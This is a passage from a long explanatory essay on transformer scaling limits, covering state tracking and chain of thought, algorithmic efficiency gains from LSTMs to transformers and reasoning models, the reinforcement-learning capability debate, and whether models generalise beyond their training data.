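Kaplan and colleagues found that a network's shape has little effect on its loss. But shape matters a great deal in the cups task, which requires state tracking, so a developer who chose a shape by its loss could miss a large difference in that ability.

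Adding layers counts as scale, so a larger model can solve the cup problem for a list of any stated length, and the number of layers needed grows slowly with that length. The design limit applies to a single model with a fixed number of layers that must handle every length. Some other tasks need the number of layers to grow more quickly. For solving systems of linear equations, for example, it would have to grow faster than any power of the logarithm of the input length, if another common conjecture is true.

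### Written steps turn the limit into a cost

With a chain of thought, a model can write down the order of the cups after each swap. To work out the next order, it only has to read the last one it wrote and the next swap, which takes a fixed number of layers. The text stores the order between steps, as a recurrent network's state would. A longer list of swaps requires more text and therefore more inference compute.

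Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from different amounts of writing. For an input of n tokens, their results are as follows:

| Steps written before the answer | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only tasks in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Every task that needs only a fixed amount of memory, including the five cups |
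| About n² | Also find out whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the tasks that an ordinary computer can do in polynomial time |

The two authors later showed in their 2025 paper that a transformer that writes about log n steps stays inside TC⁰. The positive results assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to how the network rescales its internal values. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion under different assumptions. It proves that, even at fixed precision, a transformer that writes T steps can compute anything a circuit with T gates can, if the transformer's width grows with the logarithm of the input length.

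Chain of thought is therefore a change of design that makes an infinite R finite. A model that writes each order in five tokens needs about 5,000 tokens for a thousand swaps, which is feasible. If the number of steps grows with the square of the input length, an input of 10,000 tokens would need 100 million steps. Merrill and Sabharwal say that step counts that grow with the highest powers of the input length are probably impractical for a large model. Researchers have also proved that several standard problems require a minimum number of written steps, so better training can't always shorten the text.

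Another way to get more steps is to use a looped transformer, which sends its results through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. For the cups, the number of loops needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of swaps, because the network can merge pairs of swaps. A thousand swaps would take on the order of ten loops, rather than a thousand written arrangements of the cups. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), earlier work has shown that a looped transformer can do every deterministic computation that chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds.

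### The serial scaling hypothesis

The merging method works for the cups because any stretch of the list can be summarised without knowing where the cups were when it began. Other tasks don't seem to have such summaries. In the cellular automaton Rule 110, each cell in a row is black or white, and eight rules determine its next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Researchers have proved that such a row can carry out any computation, given enough cells and time. As far as anyone knows, working out the row's colours after a million updates takes close to a million steps in sequence.

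In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) call a problem inherently serial if no circuit family of reasonable size can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input length. They assume, as most computer scientists do, that some problems solvable in polynomial time are inherently serial. The cup problem is parallel by this definition, so the hypothesis concerns harder problems. The hypothesis is that in many important areas, including reasoning, planning and physical simulation, more parallel computation will not be enough and progress requires more sequential steps. A shallow network could make up for missing steps only with an enormous width, which Liu and colleagues expect would also require an enormous amount of training data.

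They ran no new experiments, but they cite several by other researchers. In a simulated task where a humanoid body learns to move, a network with 8 layers of width 256 did better than one with 4 layers of width 4,096, even though the wider network had roughly a hundred times as many weights. On four sets of mathematics problems, one long chain of thought gave better results than a vote among several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens.

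This evidence shows that sequential steps are often a better use of computation than parallel ones. It is weaker support for the claim that the tasks are inherently serial, which concerns how the required computation grows with the size of the problem. The case is least convincing for mathematics, because a typical school word problem has only a handful of operations, few enough for a fixed number of layers to handle. Liu and colleagues point out that such a problem resembles a circuit of arithmetic operations, and that evaluating these circuits is inherently serial in general. They also acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most practical cases, and that an approximate answer is sometimes good enough.

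A new theorem shows that diffusion models, which produce images or text by refining a noisy version over many rounds, can only solve problems in TC⁰ if the network used in each round is limited to TC⁰. This holds even with infinitely many rounds, though the theorem assumes that the network is well trained and that the complexity of the output stays fixed as the input grows. Consistent with this result, one diffusion language model had similar perplexity with 32 rounds and with 1,024. Repeating a computation therefore helps only if each round can build on new intermediate results, as it can in a chain of thought.

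### Where a transformer keeps its state

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, April 2026) is a position paper from Google DeepMind that reports no experiments of its own. It argues that when a network tracks a changing state, and each new state depends on the last one, the new state has to appear in a higher layer. The state moves up with each change until no layers are left. Mozer and colleagues accept that merging can slow this climb, but note that proving such a solution exists doesn't mean training will find it.

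Mozer and colleagues describe a second difficulty, which can appear long before the model runs out of layers. In a story about a man who goes fishing and drives to the bank, a model may work out only in its upper layers that "bank" means the side of a river. The lower layers can't use that conclusion when they process later words. When asked whether the man would find a cash machine there, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that this was highly likely, just after discussing what to wear on a river bank. They say that newer models make this mistake much less often.

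In another of their examples, the model has to pick a number between 1 and 100 for the user to guess. A fast version of Gemini 3 answered that its number was lower than 60, then lower than 41, and then higher than 70. A version with chain of thought wrote down 42 as its number, but when the user guessed 42, it answered that the number was lower.

These examples show that models can be unreliable, but they are weak evidence for a limit on depth. Three guesses require far fewer layers than a modern model has. In the last case, according to Mozer and colleagues, the number was still in the model's input, and comparing 42 with 42 takes almost no computation. A transformer can in principle do all of this, so the failures probably come from what the models learned.

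One objection to chain of thought is that people interpret a word or follow a conversation without spelling out each inference, and a model should be able to do the same. Researchers who raise it favour designs in which upper layers pass results back to lower layers as the text goes on. Such a network could keep track of a state indefinitely, but it would have to process its training text in order, losing some of the parallel training that made large transformers possible.

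### Outputs that no prompt can produce

All the limits so far are on computing answers. In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) study a limit on which texts a transformer can produce at all. Their paper, from the machine learning conference ICML, starts by counting prompts. A prompt enters the network as m vectors of d numbers each. If every number lies between −r and r, and the network can't distinguish values closer together than ε, it can distinguish at most

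(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

prompts. Suppose that the model always picks its most probable token, so that each prompt leads to one output. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vⁿ possible outputs of length n. Once Vⁿ is larger than the number of prompts, some outputs can't occur. This happens when

n > m · d · ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V

As an invented example, if each vector has 1,000 entries, each with 1,024 distinguishable values, and the vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, the formula gives 625 output tokens for each vector in the prompt. Beyond that length, there are sequences that no prompt can produce, even one made of vectors that match no word. Meyer and colleagues report that their bound is within a factor of ten of what they measured for models of several designs and sizes.

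The counting argument applies to any program that gives one output per input, not only to transformers, because such a program can't have more outputs than inputs. But a transformer with fixed precision can produce only a finite number of different outputs, even if its prompts can be of any length. Above some length, the share of sequences it can produce falls exponentially. So, unlike a simple copying program, a given transformer can't reproduce texts of unlimited length. Meyer and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why models copy almost perfectly up to a certain length and then fail abruptly. If the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, it may produce a sequence it otherwise couldn't, but never with a probability above one half.

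This limit is compatible with the proofs that a transformer with an unlimited chain of thought can carry out any computation, because those proofs let the network's precision or width grow slowly as the text gets longer, while Meyer and colleagues hold both fixed. The limit also matters less in practice than the word "most" suggests, because nearly all long sequences of tokens are gibberish that nobody would ask for. The practical difficulty is in exactly copying long material such as keys, logs or tables of figures, which a file system does easily.

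### From theorem to forecast

The proofs that transformers can't track state don't rule out producing a reliable assistant through more scale. They concern exact answers in the worst case, on inputs of unlimited length. In any real job the length is limited, and a model with 80 layers could in principle follow 260,000 swaps in one pass, many more than a novel or a business meeting contains.

In practice, models fail well before that point, because training may never find the parameters a network needs to do a task. Merrill and colleagues may have seen this in the same experiments on rearrangements. One set had 60 elements, like the five-object set, but a simpler structure, so TC⁰ circuits can handle sequences of any length. Transformers still needed more layers for longer sequences. Either transformers can't do everything TC⁰ circuits can, or training failed to find the solution.

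What a transformer learns also depends on its training data. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) studies how transformers learn to tell whether a path connects two points in a network, and finds that they learn a general method only from suitable examples. Earlier work it cites found that leading models were almost perfect on small networks, but that transformers had more trouble learning the task on larger ones. A proof that transformers can do the task can also rely on unusual conditions. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs only 32 layers for networks of up to 128 points, but it gives the model about two million blank tokens as working space.

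Success on a test can also be misleading. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) found that trained models follow rearrangements either by merging them, much as in the proof, or by a method that starts with a shortcut based on parity (whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even). *Chess-World-Model* (2026) warns that many tests of state tracking are so small or regular that a larger model can pass by memorising parts of the problem. It proposes a test based on ten million chess games. A rising score on a small test might therefore come from better memory, without any improvement in tracking.

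Theoretical limits can easily be misapplied to explain a low score. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, by Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), reviews the depth results along with others, then notes that the best model had solved only 29.2 percent of the hardest problems in the FrontierMath test. It treats such scores as a sign of how intrinsically difficult exact, rule-based reasoning is. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of those problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Models write long chains of thought before answering such questions, so the limit on a single pass didn't apply and the low score was not evidence for it.

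Real systems also use notes and tools. A language model can write and run a program of a few lines that tracks the cups through any list. Splitting a task into separate calls also helps. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, gave eight open models tasks with tool calls nested eight levels deep, so that each call depended on the result of the one inside it. Accuracy was between 1 and 15 percent, but rose to between 43 and 99 percent when the models handled one level at a time.

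Zhang and colleagues connect this gain to a limit on depth, but their theory partly assumes such a limit, and their other experiments gave mixed results. They trained 54 transformers on a number puzzle that requires searching through combinations. Doubling the width changed the best accuracy by less than one percentage point, as the theory would suggest. Deep networks beat wide ones by up to 11 points with an older method of marking each token's position, but the gap was less than one point with a newer method. Much of the apparent benefit of depth in that experiment therefore came from a problem with how the models represented position.

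Sceptics can reply that a workaround may be too expensive or too unreliable to count as having the ability. Some models in the nested-call experiment still failed more than half the time after the task had been split up. Errors in written steps also compound. At 99.9 percent accuracy per swap, a model that never corrects a mistake gets through a thousand swaps without error only 37 percent of the time. If a developer limits the number of tokens to save money, the model may guess wrongly where a longer calculation would have given the right answer.

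This limit matters less when the state is easy to write down. The order of five cups fits in a few words, and a program can update it perfectly. In a long negotiation, the state includes what each person wants, what they have promised and what they think the others know. No ready-made program tracks all that, and a model that wrote out every change after each sentence would produce far more text than the conversation. No theorem shows that a transformer can't follow such a negotiation in one pass, but none of the workarounds guarantees that a model can follow it.

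## What past changes of design achieved

A transformer that writes out its steps can track five cups through any number of swaps, which it almost certainly can't do in a single pass. Few changes of design remove a limit like that. Most have reduced the compute needed for an existing ability, by an amount that can depend on the size of the model.

### Constant savings and better exponents

A change of design can affect the resource requirement R in three ways. It may divide R by about the same number at every scale. It may raise the exponent b in the scaling law, so that the reduction factor grows as models get larger. Or it may add an ability the old design lacked, which makes an infinite R finite.

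Researchers measure how much compute a new design saves with the compute-equivalent gain. This is the compute the old design needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by the compute the new design needs to reach the same level. If the old design needs 300 units of compute and the new one needs 100, the gain is 3.

In an invented example, a design has a reducible loss (the part above the floor) of 1 after one unit of compute, and this loss falls as C^(−0.1). One improvement makes every level of loss four times cheaper. Another raises the exponent to 0.125. The compute needed is then:

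| Reducible loss | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 1,024 | 1 million | 1.1 billion |
| Constant fourfold saving | 256 | 262,000 | 268 million |
| Exponent of 0.125 | 256 | 65,500 | 17 million |

A developer who tested a constant saving and a better exponent only as far as a loss of 1/2 would think them equally good. At a loss of 1/8, the better exponent reduces the compute needed by a factor of 64. Each further halving of the loss takes 256 times the compute instead of 1,024 times. Ord's objection that better algorithms lower only the constant a therefore applies to constant savings but not to a better exponent.

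Layer normalization, which keeps a network's internal values in a steady range, seems to reduce the computation needed for training by a similar proportion whatever the network's size. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* notes that it sped up the much smaller networks of 2016 and that developers still use it.

### From LSTMs to transformers

Before the transformer, strong language models often used the LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or by half every eight months. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which changes produced this gain.

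They began with ablations, experiments that remove one component and measure the effect. They put older versions of parts, such as the normalization and the method of marking each token's position, back into a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer parts cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped, so multiplying them together, along with the gain from replacing the LSTM, gave a total of 21.7, while the measured total was only 7.9. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data, better tokens and one further change of architecture raised the 7.9 to about 76, which is still 290 times smaller than 22,000.

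Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each design. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. With those exponents, halving the reducible loss takes about 31,000 times the compute for an LSTM and 1,700 times for a transformer. Transformers built with components from around 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, so later refinements hardly changed it.

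On the fitted curves, each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. The transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 7 at 10¹⁶ operations and about 340 at 10²². Gundlach and colleagues estimate a factor of 77 at the compute levels of 2017.

The Chinchilla rule, which divides compute more evenly between model size and data, also saves more at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 compute levels, replacing the LSTM with an early transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule by 3.7 and everything else they counted by 2.6, for a combined factor of about 3,360. Because the factors multiply, they compare logarithms. Measured this way, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, whose savings both depend on scale, account for 88 percent of the total. At 10¹⁶ operations, all the improvements together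 might reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 20.

These totals rest on a long extrapolation. By the 6ND rule, the largest transformer run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, and the total applies to runs roughly 65,000 times larger. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25 percent smaller or larger, while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ operations at its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also note that researchers spent years learning to train transformers well, and that nobody has tuned large LSTMs with the same care. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as conclusively shown that progress has favoured large scales. The experiments are too small to justify that confidence, though the difference in slope is clear within the range tested.

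One of the supposedly constant savings in compute may also depend on scale. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the network's parameters. Gundlach and colleagues count this as a constant twofold saving, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the saving grows with compute. Their estimates differ widely, from 7-fold at 10²² operations in one to 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other.

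### How fast algorithms really improve

A better scaling exponent makes a yearly rate of progress hard to interpret, because the rate depends on the baseline. Suppose developers adopt the transformer once, then train larger transformers each year without changing anything else. Their models become more efficient every year relative to an LSTM with the same compute, but not relative to last year's transformer design. For one series of mixture-of-experts models, Gundlach and colleagues find that efficiency grows 63 percent a year when the baseline is an LSTM and doesn't grow when it is an ordinary transformer.

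In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) uses this argument to reject the claim that efficiency has doubled every eight months through a stream of new ideas. He thinks the transformer was a very large improvement and that later changes to the core learning method have raised efficiency perhaps another tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He treats other advances separately. Longer context windows have probably been important, but he doesn't know how to measure their value. Fitting the computation to particular chips saves money, but the gains are limited because a chip can't be used beyond its full capacity. Better data raises performance on benchmarks. He doesn't think a single efficiency figure can describe learning from human feedback or reasoning at length, because both change what models do.

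Byrnes also doubts a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that better algorithms and engineering cut costs about fourfold a year, which would compound to a factor of 16,000 over seven years. Byrnes suspects that some gains are counted twice. If a company buys more chips and its use of them drops from 60 to 40 percent of their top speed, engineers who bring it back to 60 percent have made a 1.5-fold improvement. But anyone who multiplies that improvement by the growth in chips counts it again. Amodei gave the fourfold figure for 2025 and a much lower one for 2020, so compounding it over seven years is unfair to him. Byrnes has heard this reply and still finds the implied total unbelievable. He says he has never trained a language model and wrote the post quickly, hoping for corrections.

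Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a recent program that trains a model to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. The training run costs $73, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold saving came from cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better learning methods (5), better engineering (2.5) and better data (8). The split is a guess, so the example is consistent with his account but doesn't confirm it.

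MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a far higher estimate. It tracks the least training compute any model has used to reach each level on an index of benchmark scores, and finds that this amount falls about 60-fold a year. Developers can train a small model on the output of a large one, and the large model's training compute isn't counted in the small model's total. Catching up can therefore take far less compute than reaching a level first. Byrnes's 30 percent covers only the learning method, so both figures could be roughly right.

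### What reasoning models changed

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. Its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, could already reason in written steps. OpenAI added reinforcement learning on this written reasoning, called a chain of thought, and let the model reason at much greater length before answering. In the usual version of this training, a program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 if not.

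Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's models against their pretraining compute, then used it to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Estimates across several tests and models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20 percent more training compute than the models they came from.

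Reasoning models also use more compute to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its extended thinking multiplies that by another 10 to 20. Roughly half of the gain between the two models came from the training and half from the longer thinking. Epoch AI assumes that 3.7 is essentially 3.5 with reasoning training added, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed. The tenfold gain in training compute therefore came partly from using more inference compute.

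The benefit was also uneven. An early reasoning model reached the 62nd percentile of human competitors in programming contests, compared with the 11th for GPT-4o, according to *Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, transformed the industry*. But about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, including one on identifying where a photograph was taken. OpenAI found little improvement in personal writing. Epoch AI suspects that the gains are largest on tasks where a program can check the answer, because these provide a clear training signal.

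A tenfold gain measured at one scale could stay the same at larger scales or grow. Forethought says that no one has measured how the gain from reasoning training changes with compute, but gives a reason to expect it to grow. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. If a small model solves one problem in a million, almost every attempt goes unrewarded and the model has little to learn from. A larger model that solves one in twenty can learn from the same problems.

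### New abilities or old ones drawn out

Reasoning models raise a harder question about the third effect, an ability that the old design lacked. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current methods don't create such abilities. They let each model try a problem many times and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

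pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model (one before reinforcement learning) solves each of two problems 1 percent of the time. In 256 attempts, it has a 92 percent chance of solving each at least once. Reinforcement learning then raises its success rate to 60 percent on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 1 to 30 percent, but the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 92 to 50 percent.

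Yue and colleagues found this pattern when they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained further by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

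With many attempts, a model could guess some answers correctly, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models could solve. The base model had solved 25 of these and had reasoned soundly at least once on 24 of them. The pattern was similar in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. The base model also gave fairly high probabilities to the trained model's chains of reasoning. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning did extend the range of problems it could solve.

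Later studies have limited the conclusion. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills in new ways if it already has each basic skill, and otherwise only amplifies what the model can already do. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) studies a number puzzle and finds that how quickly a model learns depends on how a problem combines its parts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training on a planned sequence of problems can improve a model's reasoning beyond what its base version can do.

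The clearest disagreement comes from agents that use tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the trained agent's lead over the base model grew with more attempts, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found. But the training worked mainly by shifting the agent toward strategies the base model already used sometimes, especially in how it used information it had looked up.

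Those two findings can both be true if a task has many steps. Suppose a task has ten steps and the base model chooses well 10 percent of the time at each. It can already make a good choice at any step, but its chance of making all ten in one attempt is one in ten billion, so no practical number of attempts would find a success. If training makes those same choices more likely, raising each to 90 percent, the chance of finishing the task becomes 35 percent.

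Much of the dispute therefore depends on how many attempts count as having an ability. Yue and colleagues note that a program picking tokens at random would eventually write a correct solution, but only after far more attempts than anyone could make, whereas their base models produced correct answers within 128 or 1,024 attempts. An ability that appears once in a thousand attempts is useful almost only to someone who can check every answer automatically. In terms of R, reinforcement learning certainly reduces the inference compute needed per success, and for long tasks the reduction can be so large that it works like a new ability.

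Yue and colleagues tested public training methods from early 2025 on fairly small models, and they thought longer training and more interaction with an environment might give different results. In September 2026, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* still called it unclear whether models can combine learned skills on new problems.

### The acceleration of 2024

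If reasoning models were a major change, the Epoch Capabilities Index should show it. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points per year before April 2024 and about 15 per year afterwards. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. Epoch AI says the acceleration in its index "roughly coincides" with the rise of reasoning models, but it began five months before o1-preview was released.

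Scores for models without reasoning training show what happened in between. Epoch AI gives these values for some of the models that held the lead in that group:

| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 132.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |

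The best score barely moved for almost a year, then rose by 6 points in seven months, before any rival had a reasoning model to copy. GPT-4 partly explains this pattern. It was an outlier when it came out, as The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* points out, and other companies needed about a year to match it. The resulting flat stretch just before April 2024 makes the later rise look more like an acceleration. The early scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for GPT-4 runs from 121 to 130.

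Reasoning models brought a visible jump. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7, while the best model without reasoning training scored 135.2. That lead equaled about six months of progress at the later pace. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted later scores. On three of four measures, the best predictions came from using separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The line for reasoning models had a one-off jump and was two to three times as steep.

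The evidence for faster improvement is weaker than the evidence for the jump. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. But the 6-point figure is measured from GPT-4's release in March 2023, so it includes the long period when GPT-4 held the lead. From Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, models without reasoning training gained 11 points in a year. Some of that gain may come from reasoning models, because developers can train ordinary models on their output, as DeepSeek partly did with V3.

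The effect of reinforcement learning is also hard to separate from the effects of longer answers and more inference compute, since all of these arrived within a few months. The three measures on which progress sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming. The remaining measure gives a model five attempts at unusual machine learning problems, without outside tools. A single straight line fitted its results best, though they cover only about a year before reasoning models.

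It is fair to attribute the jump in late 2024, and some of the faster progress after it, to reasoning models. But the rise was already under way in the spring, so they can't have started it.

### How changes of design arrive

In these cases, important design changes tended to involve little code, depend on scale that developers had already reached, and seem more significant in hindsight than they did at first. Each of these patterns has exceptions.

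Some of the design changes that mattered most were small. The Chinchilla rule required almost no new code, since it only meant training smaller models on more text. The reward in reasoning training can be as simple as a 1 for a correct answer and a 0 for a wrong one. The transformer was a bigger change because it replaced the whole network, though its main mechanism, attention, was already in use. But most small changes had small effects, and people remember the few that mattered. The components in Gundlach's ablations typically reduced the compute needed by well under a factor of two.

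Some changes of design depended more than others on earlier scaling. Byrnes suggests that the Chinchilla correction came late because it made little difference until training runs became very large and finding it required many expensive runs. Reasoning training needs a base model that already succeeds some of the time. But the transformer was already about seven times as efficient as the LSTM at a scale that Gundlach's group could study in three days on eight older chips.

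Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that new designs have been useful because they let scaling continue once an old design had stopped turning scale into results efficiently. This explanation fits reasoning models, which arrived while OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat. It fits the transformer less well, because in Gundlach's experiments the LSTM's loss was still falling along a power law, though more slowly than the transformer's.

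Hindsight matters most for design changes whose savings grow with scale. The transformer's advantage rose from tens of times to hundreds of times as training runs grew, and estimates of the savings from mixture-of-experts models have also gone up. The gain from o1 on mathematics and science tests was obvious at once, but it took longer to establish how far that gain extended. Progress in other fields of computing looks smoother. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes a review of chess programs, physics simulations and several kinds of optimization that found mostly incremental gains, which formed a fairly smooth curve over the years.

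Researchers usually try ideas on small models first, but a small test can make an idea look better or worse than it would at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some new designs may do worse than the old one at small scale but better at large scale, so a laboratory could discard them too early. Forethought cites a study that found the opposite pattern when training data was filtered, which helped models trained with little compute and hurt those trained with a lot.

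## Problems unlike the training data

Yue and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning mostly draws out solutions that the base model could already find. Some critics go further and say that any language model can only recombine what it has seen in training, so it will never solve a problem that calls for a new idea, however large it gets. If they are right, R is infinite for original work, and people who do such work differ from language models in kind.

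### Between, beyond and outside the data

Testing this claim requires a definition of "beyond the training data". *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) distinguishes three ways of generalising from known points. Suppose a surveyor has measured the temperature at 0, 10 and 20 kilometres along a straight road.

- Interpolation estimates a value between known points, such as the temperature at 5 kilometres.
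- Extrapolation continues past them along the same line, for example to 30 kilometres.
- Hyperpolation, Ord's own term, moves in a direction in which the known points don't vary at all, for example to a field 5 kilometres north of the road.

The exact definitions use weighted sums of the known points x₁ to xₙ:

x = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ,  where α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ = 1

Estimating the value at a new point x is interpolation if weights between 0 and 1 can produce x. The 5-kilometre point, for example, is half the 0-kilometre point plus half the 10-kilometre point. The estimate is extrapolation if only weights outside that range can produce x. The 30-kilometre point, for example, is 1.5 times the 20-kilometre point minus 0.5 times the 0-kilometre point. No weights can produce a point in the field, because every weighted sum lies on the road.

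Hyperpolation sometimes works. A lamp near a wall can cast a patch of light whose edge follows the curve √(x² + 1). Infinitely many surfaces contain that curve, but the simplest is a cone, √(x² + y²), which the wall cuts at y = 1. Someone who recognises the cone can predict whether the lamp will light an object in the middle of the room, even though every observation came from the wall. The cone's formula is simpler than the curve's because it has no constant term. Ord suspects that hyperpolation has a clear best answer mainly when the whole shape is simpler than the observed slice.

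Ord argued in 2024 that AI systems lacked fundamental creativity because they were poor at hyperpolation, which means going in new directions instead of filling gaps between old ideas. He saw quantum mechanics and non-Euclidean geometry as examples of hyperpolation. As suggestive evidence, he pointed out that large general-purpose models had apparently produced no new results in mathematics or science.

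He also described an exception, which was that some models could turn a photograph into a short video, adding the dimension of time. They had learned to do this from a great many videos, so their output went beyond the photograph but may not have gone beyond their training data. Whether something counts as hyperpolation can depend on whether one compares it with the input or with the training data.

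The simplest version of the critics' claim, that models only interpolate, is false under these definitions. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) shows that when data has many dimensions, a new example almost never lies between the old ones unless the number of examples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, each made up of 10,000 numbers that vary independently. A new example can lie between the old ones only if each of its numbers falls between the smallest and largest in that position among the old examples, and the chance of that is (999/1001)^10,000, or about two in a billion. Ordinary image classifiers therefore work well on new pictures that don't lie between the ones they were trained on.

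A stronger version of the claim relies on the fact that real data fills only a small part of the space of possibilities. The positions of mobile phones, for example, lie close to the curved surface of the Earth. Ord suggests extending his definition to such surfaces, so that hyperpolation would mean leaving them, as a phone in orbit does. Models often fail on inputs far from their training data, but nobody has mapped the corresponding surface for ideas, so no one can measure whether a new proof lies on it. Researchers have had to test the claim on particular tasks.

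### Longer calculations and larger puzzles

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem, which all combine many small steps. GPT-4 multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers correctly 59 percent of the time. Versions of GPT-3 trained specifically on multiplication were almost perfect on numbers of the lengths in their training data but failed on longer ones. Dziri and colleagues concluded that transformers match parts of a problem to parts from their training data, which the paper calls "linearized subgraph matching".

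Their low scores are now mainly of historical interest, because Deng and colleagues later taught the much smaller GPT-2 Small to multiply far longer numbers. That experiment did not test problems longer than those in training, so it does not weaken the earlier finding that the models failed on them.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had not reached their token limit.

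Alex Lawsen replied that part of this collapse came from the test. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, which is 32,767 for 15 disks. At ten tokens per move, writing them out would take about 330,000 tokens, and the models could write at most 64,000. When Lawsen asked for a program that generates the moves, models succeeded with 15 disks. In another puzzle, about ferrying people across a river, the larger versions had no solution, so the models could only fail.

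These objections don't explain the whole result. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi broke down at around 10 disks, even though the 1,023 moves required would have fitted within the limit. But compounding errors could explain this, since even one mistake per thousand moves would spoil most attempts. That would be a failure to carry out a familiar method reliably, which has little to do with new ideas.

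The river puzzle is better evidence for the critics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed a solvable version that takes only 11 moves, but it could solve a Tower of Hanoi that takes 31. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger river puzzles are rare on the web. If so, the model's success depended more on familiarity with the puzzle than on the length of the solution. The result is still weak evidence about what a larger or better-trained model could do.

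### A rule with one entry missing

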